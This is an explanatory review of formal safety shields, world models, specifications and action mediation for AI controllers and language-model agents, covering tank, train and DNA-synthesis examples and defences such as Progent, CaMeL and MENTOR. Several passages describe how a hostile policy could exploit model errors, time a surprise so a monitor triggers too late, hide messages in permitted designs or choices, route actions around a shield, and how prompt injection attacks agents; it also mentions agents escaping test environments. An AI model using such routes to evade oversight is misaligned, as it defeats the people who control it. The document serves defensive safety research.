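The theorem shows that misranked policies exist, but not that a learner will find them, and some learners evidently don't. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards on a simple task, swinging up a jointed pendulum, and found little difference. The paper suggests this was because its method looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

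In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), a policy trained only inside a learned model of a game with ten heroes won 70.2 per cent of its real games on one of the two sides. The researchers repeatedly played real games with the latest policy and retrained the model on the results. With the policy's training method held fixed, using the retrained model raised the real win rate by 9.2 percentage points (uncertainty range 3.5 to 14.7). They conclude that a world model is wrong in the situations the policy reaches. Their remedy works for a game, but it requires letting the policy make its mistakes in reality first.

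Developers have started to train language-model agents in a similar way. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) replaces the slow step of running an agent's experiments with a language model's predictions of their results. The paper acknowledges that the agent then optimises the predicted score, which may differ from the real one. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) cites evidence that when a learned model supplies the reward, the gap between predicted and true reward grows as optimisation continues.

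All of these policies trained inside a model. A policy that trains in the real world behind a shield learns from the real consequences of its actions. If an empty tank reduces its reward, it will learn to avoid levels where that happens, even if the shield permits them. The danger remains when a violation doesn't reduce the policy's reward, or is so rare that it never occurs in training. A sound model also has no omissions for a policy to exploit.

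### Shields with a wrong model

There is little direct evidence about shields. No published experiment seems to have run a highly capable policy behind a fixed shield long enough to show whether the policy would seek out errors in the shield's model. Wang and colleagues found few studies that measured both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the resulting plans.

A shield can fail because its model is wrong, even when the policy does not exploit the error. In the version of *Seaquest* that Georgescu and colleagues used, oxygen ran out faster in the test than in training. The shield built from the original model kept the submarine within the rules in every training episode but in no test episode, and the average score fell from 224 to 0. The success rate of a simpler hand-written shield fell from 100 to 1 per cent.

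The mine pump's fixed shield also succeeded completely in training and then failed every test. Two methods that train a policy to respect constraints without a shield did little better. They also succeeded in training, but then met the requirements in only 1 per cent of test episodes.

These results agree with the aircraft experiments by Kouskoulas and colleagues, in which near-collisions returned when tracking was noisier than the proofs assumed. In each case the researchers chose a deviation that mattered, so the figures show how badly a guarantee can fail but not how often it would fail in normal use.

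### Vague models and unknown probabilities

Nora Ammann defends vague models by distinguishing accuracy from exactness. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be accurate without predicting the exact temperature. She also mentions a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but approximating it with three imaginary springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people.

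She is right that a guarantee doesn't require precise prediction, but an imprecise statement can still be false. "Customers draw at most 1 unit" doesn't predict the exact demand, yet it is false if someone draws 2. The robot only partly supports her argument because, as she acknowledges, nobody had proved a limit on the error of those springs. They were good enough to win at table tennis, where an occasional missed ball does no harm.

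Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that a sound model of a complicated real system can still permit anything useful. That depends on whether physical limits, such as a pipe's maximum flow, restrict what can happen. A model in which people might respond to an AI agent's message in any way would be sound, but a shield based on it might have to block every message.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for unknown probabilities (Knightian uncertainty) in their world models. They require the model to cover all future effects of the AI that are relevant to the specification, and to overapproximate those effects "if feasible". They also concede that a perfect theory of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply and that have to be inferred from data.

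A single model estimated from data contains statistical errors that undermine a safety guarantee, so one approach is to learn a set of models instead. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that permits only policies that are safe under every model in the set. The set is wide enough to contain the true probabilities with high confidence, and it shrinks as data accumulate, which gives the policy more freedom.

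Data alone cannot show that something never happens. If customers have not drawn 2 units in 1,000 observed steps, the probability of such a draw could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent per step, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, there is about a 95 per cent chance of at least one in the next 1,000 steps. A shield that learns from this record can limit the risk but can't eliminate it, though a narrower outlet could prevent such draws. The calculation also assumes that customers keep behaving as they did when engineers collected the data.

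### Shields that learn

Some shields start with a cautious model and relax it during operation. Feng and colleagues do this by proving safety for a whole family of models at once. In one of their examples, a train must stop before a given point. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The proof uses only limits on these constants. If θ is at least θ₀, φ is at most φ₀ and the maximum braking command is B, the train can always brake at a rate of at least θ₀B − φ₀. At speed v, it therefore needs a distance of at most

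v² / 2(θ₀B − φ₀)

Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared. If engineers initially know only that θ is at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.2, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.6 and the shield must allow 333 metres for braking. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ at most 0.05, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.9 and the distance falls to 222 metres. The same proof covers both cases, and new limits can only enlarge the set of states the shield treats as safe.

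Measurements contain noise, so each new limit has a small probability of being wrong. The system draws these probabilities from a fixed safety budget, which caps the chance that at least one limit is wrong. The policy may choose which measurements to combine and how much of the budget to use on them, but it can't see their values beforehand or reuse them in a later update. Otherwise it could pick the few readings that happened to make the brakes look strong, and the statistics would no longer be valid.

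Feng and colleagues compared a learner without a shield, one with the adaptive shield, and one with the same shield but no updates. The last three columns of the table give the average reward in testing.

| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly route | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on varied routes, irregular track | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
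| Train on varied routes, regular track | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge in the dark | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither shield allowed any crashes, in training or in testing. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward the fixed one lost, and in the bridge task the fixed shield prevented the robot from learning to cross at all. In the aircraft task, the adaptive shield treats the other aircraft as an adversary until there is evidence that it follows the standard avoidance rules, and then permits gentler manoeuvres.

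The simulators behaved as the proofs assumed, so the absence of crashes doesn't show that the guarantees hold in the real world. The safety theorem applies only if the real system belongs to the family of models, the sensor noise has the assumed distribution, and θ and φ stay constant. If rain makes the rails slippery after the train has measured its brakes on dry ones, the shield keeps the old limits, because the method only ever tightens them.

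*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), also by Fulton and Platzer, instead describes a method that keeps a set of candidate models, permits only actions that are safe under all of them, and discards any model that observations contradict. This works well when the candidates make conflicting predictions. If the tank's pump is one of two types, delivering either 2 or 1.5 units per order, one accurate measurement shows which type it is. But small draws are consistent with the model in which customers draw at most 2 units, so no number of them can rule it out, and the shield would have to keep allowing for larger draws indefinitely.

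Other methods estimate the probabilities in the model while the policy is training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in most of its test environments such a shield led to about as many violations as a shield that knew the true model. That is a good result for efficiency, but it does not show that the shield prevents all violations. Heck and colleagues point out that adaptive models provide provable safety only if they come with formal guarantees of their own accuracy. Delgrange sets out a research agenda, not yet a working system, in which an agent would keep such guarantees up to date as it learns and treat places like the warehouse shortcut as uncertified until it has enough data about them.

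### Detecting the error in time

The remaining defence is a monitor that compares events with the model and hands control to a backup when they don't match. Hatfield-Dodds considers this an excellent idea but remarks that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is fair if "guarantee" means certainty about the world, but when the guarantee depends on a model, it makes sense to check whether the model still fits the world.

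Such a check helps only if the deviation becomes visible while the system can still recover. In tank state (2,0), the first draw of 2 units reveals that customers can draw that much, but it also empties the tank. In (3,0), the tank survives a draw of 2 units, but if the policy has just ordered nothing, the draw leaves the tank in (1,0), and the monitor raises its alarm too late for any new order to help.

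Suppose the shield must always leave enough room for a backup to take over after one surprise draw, and the backup is the controller built for demands of up to 2. The shield then has to keep the tank out of (2,0) and force an order of 2 in four other states, including (3,0). The result is exactly the 14-state table for demands of up to 2, so adding the monitor makes the shield no less restrictive than one designed for those demands from the start.

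A monitor is more useful if the backup can do something the normal controller can't. If the backup can close the outlet to customers, the shield still has to avoid (2,0), but the policy can choose freely in eight states instead of six. Black-box Simplex relies on the same kind of safe stop. A monitor also has more time when a deviation develops slowly, as when a filter clogs over several weeks.

Some errors show up only when the system needs its safety margin. Suppose the train's shield uses a learned braking rate of 0.9 metres per second squared, but rain has since reduced the actual rate to 0.6. Nothing looks wrong while the train travels at a constant speed. If we ignore reaction time, the shield starts braking 222 metres before the stopping point. The monitor may detect the weak braking immediately, but the train now needs 333 metres to stop, so it passes the stopping point at about 42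 kilometres per hour. Testing the brakes earlier would have revealed the problem, so a monitor sometimes has to trigger a test instead of waiting for evidence.

Experiments have mostly tested detection, not recovery. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor compared a learned model's predictions with the behaviour of a real quadcopter and detected unexpected forces on it. They point out that this does not show that a controller could have switched in time to prevent harm. A correct alarm can still come after the system has left the states from which the backup has been verified to work. A monitor is also unlikely to notice a perception error if its own data come from the sensor that caused the error.

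A capable hostile policy makes the timing worse because it may be able to choose when the surprise happens. If it can persuade customers to draw 2 units, it can behave normally until the tank reaches (2,0) and message them then. Every earlier observation would have matched the model, so nothing would have triggered the monitor.

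## Whether the harms that matter can be written as specifications

A controller with a perfect model can still do harm that its specification doesn't forbid. The small water tank's specification is easy to write because a gauge measures the level and everyone agrees what a level between 1 and 9 means. "The water supply never harms anybody" is much harder to specify, because a level of 1 is harmless on most nights but not when a fire engine has just connected its hose.

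### Limits on states and definitions of harm

Engineers routinely write specifications that forbid particular states or outputs, such as a voltage above a limit or a command that isn't on an approved list. They decide beforehand which states and outputs are too dangerous, and the proof shows only that these won't occur in the model. A specification that forbids harm itself must also define which outcomes count as harm and when an action causes them. Dalrymple and colleagues cite formal definitions of harm and causation that might work, but admit that neither concept is easy to formalise in general. They also call "harm" vague because people disagree about borderline cases.

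The AI's job determines which of these a gatekeeper needs. Nora Ammann, who now runs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, wants only limits on states. For each application, people would list the states the system must not enter and set its performance goals separately, without trying to write down everything humans value. Black-box Simplex makes the proof easier, but somebody still has to specify the safe states.

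Dalrymple and colleagues agree that safety can often be defined for a single task, but think a general-purpose assistant may need a broad definition of harm. One of their examples, a medical adviser, probably needs such a definition too.

### DNA synthesis as a test case

The most disputed example is the DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds DNA molecules to order. Andrew Dickson thinks we would have to simulate whole human bodies to establish the broad claim that, for a given machine and any sequence, the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit.

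Steve Omohundro's approved list avoids that prediction. A government body or biosafety committee would put a cryptographic signature on each sequence it considers safe, so the machine's specification is short:

G(the machine makes x → the committee has signed x)

Checking a signature requires no knowledge of biology. High-security laboratories have a similar arrangement, in which committees approve risky work in advance. The drawback is that the machine blocks every harmless sequence that nobody has reviewed, which would include most new sequences in research. A list of forbidden pathogens would block very little but miss anything new.

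Ammann proposes modeling whether any protein that a sequence encodes could help a virus enter human cells, which a virus must do to infect people. This would avoid reviewing sequences one at a time, and would require a model of a tiny patch of a cell's surface, not a whole body. If the model covers every way a virus can enter, a sequence whose proteins can't help a virus enter cannot produce one that infects people.

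| Specification | What a proof would guarantee | Harmless things it blocks | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm to people (the proposal as Dickson reads it) | Nothing the machine makes will hurt anybody | None, if the prediction is exact | None in principle, but nobody can do the calculation |
| Approved list (Omohundro) | The machine makes only what the committee signed | Everything the committee hasn't reviewed | The committee's mistakes, and misuse of approved products |
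| No entry into human cells (Ammann) | No sequence yields a virus that can infect people, if the model is sound | Some gene therapies and other medicines | Any harm that doesn't depend on entering human cells |

Ammann acknowledges that her rule would block useful medicines. She therefore adds a second stage, in which scientists develop antibodies against the proteins the model flags, and the machine refuses only sequences for which they find none. She says this is beyond current capabilities. With the second stage, the guarantee would no longer rule out infection. It would ensure only that a treatment exists, and people would still have to detect the outbreak and deliver the treatment in time.

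Dickson is right that nobody can prove the broad claim. But Omohundro's machine would still be useful, because it would only have to check whether a sequence is on an approved list, rather than judge whether it is harmful. This works for DNA because experts can review a sequence before anyone makes it, most customers can wait for the review, and an approved sequence is the same molecule whoever orders it.

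### Persuasion

Conversation has none of these advantages. Restricting a chatbot to approved sentences would make it little more useful than a telephone menu, and even a sentence that is harmless to one reader can seriously harm another.

The difficulty matters because one of Ammann's reasons for containing powerful AI is that it could exploit human psychology. One commenter asked her how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A model that allows for every human reaction makes the shield block every message, but it is hard to say which reactions engineers could safely leave out, since people have sent money to strangers after reading ordinary messages. Assigning probabilities to reactions doesn't help much either, because an AI that chooses its words for their effect changes those probabilities.

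The specification is at least as hard to write as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so the rule needs a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the AI believes is harmful would avoid that need, but it would require a reliable way to determine what the AI believes, which is difficult for a black-box system.

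A specification can also contain a neural network trained to recognise a concept. For example, a network might score messages for manipulation, and a verifier might prove that a chatbot never sends one with a high score. The proof would cover only the score, so a capable policy that benefits from persuading people would have an incentive to find manipulative messages that the network scores as harmless.

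Ammann excludes chatbots from her proposal, but an AI confined to engineering problems could still hide a message to people in the details of a design that it proves safe. She would also require a proof that the design is the only correct answer. The AI can then choose only between answering and declining, which conveys at most one bit of information.

Suppose an AI plans the tank's next ten orders, each of 0 or 2 units. There are 1,024 possible plans, and if 256 of them are safe, the AI's choice among them can carry eight bits of information. If the specification requires the cheapest safe plan and includes a rule for breaking ties, only one plan qualifies. A power station or a drug, however, has vast numbers of acceptable designs, and proving that one is the best is usually much harder than proving it safe. Where uniqueness can't be achieved, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information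 the choice can carry.

Another advocate expects that penalising needless complexity during training would reduce the risk of hidden messages to an acceptable level. A critic replied that an AI can also manipulate people by leaving things out, which adds no complexity, and that failing to find a problem does not guarantee that there is none. This reply is convincing against a training penalty but weaker against a proof that the answer is unique, because an AI that answers at all then has no choice about what to include.

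### How much work remains in scope

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much economically valuable work suits formal specifications. Ammann's 2026 revision of Dalrymple's programme thesis lists 39 possible applications, including operating systems, medical devices, wastewater treatment, railway signalling and vaccine supply, and is aimed at problems worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. If all 39 were worth £500 million a year each, the total would be about £20 billion, or less than 1 per cent of a British economy of roughly £3 trillion. The comparison is crude, because other countries would benefit too and the list is only illustrative. Still, it suggests that these tools would be valuable but would not replace general-purpose AI.

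Advocates reply that very large economic growth doesn't require giving everyone direct access to a general-purpose AI, because people could agree on specifications for many narrow uses instead. Software is the best case for this view, since programmers can write formal specifications for much of it. But companies already sell general assistants, and according to the revised thesis, timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. The harms that are hardest to specify will therefore mostly come from systems that no such gatekeeper controls.

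### Harm from permitted steps

Even in a narrow domain, individually harmless actions can add up to harm. Suppose the small tank draws its water from a spring, and a neighbour's well runs dry if the tank takes more than 10 units in any eight steps. A single order of 2 units does no damage. But if the tank starts at level 2 with nothing pending and customers draw 1 unit per step, the original shield lets a policy order 2 units six times in a row, which takes 12 units from the spring in six steps.

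Temporal logic can express the missing rule, which is that no eight consecutive steps may contain more than five orders of 2. To enforce it, the shield must store the last seven orders. With nine safe levels and 2⁷ possible histories, the game has 1,152 states instead of 18, which is still tiny. The rule is also realizable, because a controller that starts at level 5 with nothing pending never breaks it if it orders 2 whenever the level plus the pending inflow is 4 or less.

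Other rules depend on the order of events. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that, whenever it is at street 5, must stay out of parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4. In logic this is

G(street 5 → (¬parking lot 2 U house 4))

The operator U, for "until", also requires the robot to reach house 4 eventually. This requirement is a liveness property, which a shield can't fully enforce. A weaker operator, W, keeps the robot out of the parking lot but doesn't require it ever to arrive. The English sentence doesn't show which operator its author wants.

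Rules about counts and order work when somebody knows in advance which combinations of steps are dangerous, but they work less well when the harm comes from what the steps mean together. Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions about an anonymous patient in a city of about a million people, and each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates. No single answer identifies the patient, but 20 answers leave one person. A limit of ten answers per user leaves about 1,000 candidates. Two users who each ask ten different questions and combine their answers can still identify the patient, even though the shield enforced the limit on both.

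A shared record of everything the agent has told anyone would solve that, but the agent would then refuse many harmless questions. The record wouldn't help if another company's agent supplied the other ten answers. A temporal specification applies only to events its monitor can observe, so it can't catch a harm whose remaining steps happen elsewhere.

### From plain language to logic

People usually state requirements in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into logic. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". In his example, a user asks to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could reasonably mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears twice, which gives 1, 3, 4. Only the user knows which reading is right.

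Even when a requirement is clear, language models often make mistakes translating it into temporal logic. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software projects and checked 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 did best, with 83 per cent correct on the first try, and GPT 5-mini did worst, with 63 per cent.

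One short requirement permitted a manual override except under two special conditions, and the models translated it correctly in only 17 per cent of attempts. A typical wrong formula required the override to be available when neither condition held but did not restrict it when one of them did, so a system could break the original rule and still satisfy the formula. In the tank example, the same mistake would be to translate "the policy may order water except during maintenance" as "if there is no maintenance, the policy may order water". A shield built on that formula would never block an order during maintenance.

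Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 errors that let a formula come out true when the requirement was violated, and 32 that left out part of the requirement. Such errors are particularly bad for a safety layer because a specification that is too weak seems to work until the harm occurs. Users notice an overly strict one sooner, because the system refuses reasonable actions.

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate English into temporal logic, then synthesised controllers from the formulas. On a test set of 1,475 formulas, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 68 to 69 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. On instructions for a particular robot, it was right only 48 per cent of the time. When the translation was correct and the software supported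 the formula, synthesis found a controller in 97 per cent of cases, and every one of those controllers met its specification. Nearly all of the failures in this experiment therefore came from translation. However, a computer generated the formulas at random, so many were more convoluted than anything an engineer would write. Some of the English was also poor, and people had to rewrite 29 per cent of the paraphrases, most of which were AI-written. The rewriting raised the models' average success rate by about 10 percentage points.

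A specification is also more likely to contain an error the more requirements it has. If each of 20 requirements independently has an 83 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 2 per cent. At 99 per cent each, that chance is still only 82 per cent.

Translation of plain-language instructions into formal specifications is becoming more accurate. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), an older model, GPT-4o, translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly, and it misread "unless" as a simple negation. Schön and colleagues replaced free text generation with a small classifier that answers fixed questions about an instruction, such as whether it names a place to avoid. In one robot domain, the classifier made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best language model they had trained for the task. It always produces a valid formula, though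 they note that a valid formula may still have the wrong meaning. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than those tested and probably do better. But when an instruction is ambiguous, such as "remove duplicates", even a better translator needs the user to say which meaning they intended.

An AI that translates requirements into specifications may be misled if it has already seen a proposed solution. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that language models wrote for faulty programs. A model wrote a valid specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of those programs. Some specifications accepted the faulty program, more often because the program had misled the model than because the specification was too weak. Letting an AI write the specification for a plan it has just proposed would therefore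 be unwise.

### Checking what a specification permits

A proof checker can't verify that a specification expresses what people want. Lahiri points out that the user is the only authority on that, and proposes using examples to test whether a specification accepts correct results and whether it rejects incorrect ones. For the second test, a program changes a correct result and checks whether the specification rejects the changed version.

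This caught an error that expert reviewers had missed. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and the reviewers rated it "strong". But it didn't require the result to contain all the common elements. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3], yet the specification also accepts [2] or an empty list.

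Such tests need examples of correct behaviour, which may have to come from the user. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs and looks for an input on which they disagree. It then asks the user which output is right and discards the programs that get it wrong. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. The programs were short benchmark problems, so the study doesn't show that the method would work for a specification of a power grid.

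Another check is to translate the formula back into English. Bayat and colleagues do this with fixed grammatical rules and ask the user to approve the result before synthesis begins. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) instead has an AI judge score the translation and withholds the formula if the score is poor. This saves the user time, but *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a benchmark in which running specifications on examples caught errors that an AI judge missed. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) describes a system that splits a description into small requirements, checks the specification against tests for them, and repairs the parts that fail.

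The most useful check for a safety layer may be a search for behaviour that the specification permits but nobody wants. Suppose the tank's controller can close the outlet to customers. Engineers could use a solver to check whether the specification allows a run in which nobody gets any water for a day. It does, because a closed outlet keeps the level between 1 and 9 indefinitely. They would then add a requirement to supply water, which may conflict with the safety limits. Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems to find such surprises, and her revised thesis includes a research goal of helping people audit specifications through edge cases and hidden assumptions.

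If a solver finds no run that leads to a bad outcome, it has proved something about the model. But somebody has to think of the bad outcome or recognise it when the search turns it up, and the model has to be able to represent it. For example, a model that contains only water levels and orders will never produce a run in which contaminated water makes people ill.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

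Some choices in a specification are moral or political, so checking can't settle them. For example, suppose a specification allows a power plant's controller to cause at most one expected death a year in a region of a million people. If the risk is spread evenly, each person's annual risk is one in a million. But the same limit permits a plan that puts all the risk on 1,000 people living next to the plant, so that each faces an annual risk of one in 1,000. A separate limit on each person's risk would prevent that, but somebody has to decide whether to include one and where to set it.

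The baseline also matters. Dalrymple's suggested limit on injuries covers people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Suppose an AI that dispatches ambulances would save 40 people a year who would otherwise die, but five others would die who would otherwise have lived, so annual deaths would fall from 100 to 65. A limit on total deaths relative to doing nothing would permit this system, but a limit of three deaths among people who would otherwise have lived would forbid it. Both rules are fairly easy to formalise, but people disagree about which is right, and the five who would die because of the system might reasonably object to a rule that ignores them.

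Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to set such limits, but that requires a procedure for reaching a decision when people disagree. The revised thesis treats this as an open research problem. Researchers would need to work out how to help people understand the risks they are judging, how to combine conflicting preferences when information about them is incomplete, and how to make the result legitimate to those it affects. The aim is specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

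That standard is hard to meet even for a water utility, which has identifiable customers and usually a regulator. For an AI whose actions affect people in many countries, no existing body has clear authority to set the limit. A company could choose a limit and prove that its system meets it, but the proof would give the people exposed to the risk no reason to accept the company's choice.

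## Whether every action passes through the safety layer

Even a perfect specification protects only against actions that reach the shield. The safety theorem assumes that the shield has permitted every action that affects the environment. Computer security specialists call this requirement complete mediation. In an influential 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson added that the checking component must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

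When the small water tank is at level 7 with 2 units pending, the shield permits only an order of 0. If nobody draws water, the level rises to 9, which is safe. But suppose the site also has a bypass valve that adds 1 unit per step, and the policy can open it through the building's maintenance software. If the policy opens the valve and nobody draws water, the tank overflows even though the shield approved every order.

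Engineers can send the valve's commands through the shield too, or disconnect the valve from every system the policy can reach. Either is better than treating the valve as part of the environment and assuming that it might open at any time. That assumption empties the winning region, because with the valve open and no demand, the level rises by 1 unit per step even if the policy orders nothing. For a general agent, engineers first have to find every route around the shield, and they don't always succeed. In 2026, AI agents got out of test environments that were supposed to contain them.

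Engineers now face this problem most often with language-model agents. A language model by itself produces only text. The software around it, called a harness, recognises some of this text as a tool call, such as a request to send an email, and carries it out. If tool calls are the agent's only way to affect anything, a check in the harness covers every action.

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) proves that safety carries over from a model of an AI agent to the running system under four assumptions. One of them, complete mediation, requires that every consequential action wait for the harness's approval and that every relevant outside event reach the harness. Engineers can enforce the first requirement by isolating the agent and giving the tools' passwords only to a trusted program, but isolation doesn't help with the second. If an incident freezes software releases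 and nobody reports it to the harness, the harness will still allow a release.

The harness must also interpret each call correctly. Gu and Zhu give the example of an interface that interprets a command to delete the live database as a command to delete the test copy. The safety layer then checks the call, but for the wrong action. They consider the interface the part most prone to error.

### From a rule to a blocked call

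Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a simple language for rules about agents. Each rule names an event, some conditions and a response. If a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the check works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a call to the transfer tool.
2. AgentSpec interrupts the agent before the tool runs and finds the rule for transfers.
3. A short program checks the rule's condition, which is that the recipient is not a verified family member.
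4. If the condition is true, AgentSpec asks the user, and the transfer goes ahead only with the user's consent.

With hand-written rules, AgentSpec caught over 90 per cent of the risky programs that a coding agent tried to run. In a simulated household, an agent without rules carried out up to 79 per cent of the hazardous instructions, depending on the category. With rules it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59 to 54 per cent. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so these results show how well the mechanism works when somebody has foreseen the danger. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87 per cent of the risky code. The o1 model's rules kept a self-driving car within the law in five of eight scenarios, whereas hand-written rules did so in all eight.

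*ShieldAgent* (2025) describes a second agent that checks the first agent's actions. The second agent looks up the rules for a proposed action, then uses stored plans from similar cases to plan how to check whether each condition is true. This can handle conditions too vague for a short program to check, but the result then depends on a language model's judgement.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Progent blocks every call that isn't on a list of permitted ones. A language model writes the first list from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the list. A solver then checks whether the new list permits any call that the old one didn't. If so, the change needs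 approval. Otherwise, it takes effect at once. Shi and colleagues prove that this prevents the agent's permissions from ever growing without approval.

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, a similar benchmark. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. But in these tests the system approved every expansion automatically, so the figures measure how good the model's lists were and provide no evidence about the proved property. When a person reviewed the first list and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6 per cent of the updates needed such a review.

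The proof does not establish that a list is correct to begin with. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on complete and correct hand-written rules. Progent can also miss some calls. Users can install it between the agent and its external tools without changing the agent's code, but it then misses calls to tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those calls by adding a few lines to the agent's code.

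### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

CaMeL, another system from 2025, prevents hidden instructions from changing the agent's plan. One language model receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes a program that fixes which tools can run and in what order. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and web pages, and the program treats its answers as data. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and can enforce rules about it, such as allowing private data to go only to certain recipients. A hidden instruction can't add a step to the program, but it may still influence the wording of a message or which of the program's branches runs.

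Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that this protection can fail when several agents work together. If one agent includes text from a database in its request to another, the second agent treats the whole request as coming from its user. An attacker's text can then change what the group does, even though each agent follows CaMeL's rules. To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues send data between agents through a separate channel, and their software rejects any request that contains text from a tool.

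They tested five models on 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with the new version. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, so it would take stronger attacks to show how much CaMeL adds for the best models.

The protection makes agents complete considerably fewer tasks. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the separate channel lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. More capable models seem less hampered by having to write the whole program before seeing any data.

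### Synthesised supervisors for agents

Gu and Zhu use Ramadge and Wonham's supervisory control to compute which states an agent can still recover from, which AgentSpec, Progent and CaMeL don't do. They describe the agent's work as a Petri net, a diagram in which marks move between places as events occur. A human approval is a mark, and a deployment uses it up, so one approval can't authorise two deployments. They treat tool results, human decisions and incidents as uncontrollable events.

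Synthesizing a supervisor for an agent that releases software exposed a flaw in the agent's workflow. Once a rollout started, nothing could stop it from going live, even if an incident then froze all releases. Checking for a freeze before the rollout starts would not prevent this. A safe supervisor exists only if the workflow includes a later step that the supervisor can refuse, such as the second phase of a two-phase rollout.

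Gu and Zhu also found a drawback to blocking as little as possible. A language-model agent often tries again after a refusal, and each attempt takes time and money. Suppose half of an agent's first proposals are to start a harmless side task, and once it has started, 95 per cent of its proposals are for a forbidden action. The most permissive supervisor allows the side task and then issues an average of 9.5 refusals per run. A stricter supervisor that refuses the side task issues an average of one. Choosing the stricter supervisor requires an estimate of how often the agent proposes each action, but a wrong estimate can't make the system unsafe, because the stricter supervisor only removes permissions.

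In *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi et al., 2026), language models translate a company's written manual into temporal logic, and an algorithm solves the resulting game between the agent and its environment. The shield blocks any call after which the agent could no longer comply with the manual, and suggests calls that would help it finish. For example, if an agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the shield suggests checking the distance first. When a shield only blocks calls, agents often repeat the blocked call until they run out of attempts.

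GPT-5.4 mini handled 34 per cent of a set of airline tasks correctly in all five attempts without MENTOR and 61 per cent with it. On retail tasks, MENTOR raised the figure from 21 to 40 per cent. A shield can therefore raise an agent's success rate, at least when success includes following the rules. But nobody has proved that the translation of the manual is correct. The shield also relies on another language model to convert requests and tool outputs into events it can track while the agent works. If that model misreads a distance, the shield acts on wrong information, as the tank's shield does when its gauge is faulty.

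| System | Where the rules come from | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec and ShieldAgent | People, written policies or a language model | Nothing about where a permitted action may lead |
| Progent | A language model, with optional hand-written rules | Permissions never grow without approval |
| CaMeL | A program that a language model writes from the user's request | Untrusted text can't add steps to a single agent's plan |
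| MENTOR | Synthesis from a language model's translation of a manual | The agent can still comply, if the translation and the event labels are right |
| Gu and Zhu's harness | Synthesis from a model of the workflow | The agent never reaches a forbidden state, under the four assumptions |

### Information in permitted outputs

Progent and MENTOR check tool calls but not the agent's written answers. Even if they checked the answers too, a policy could still send a message through its choice among permitted actions.

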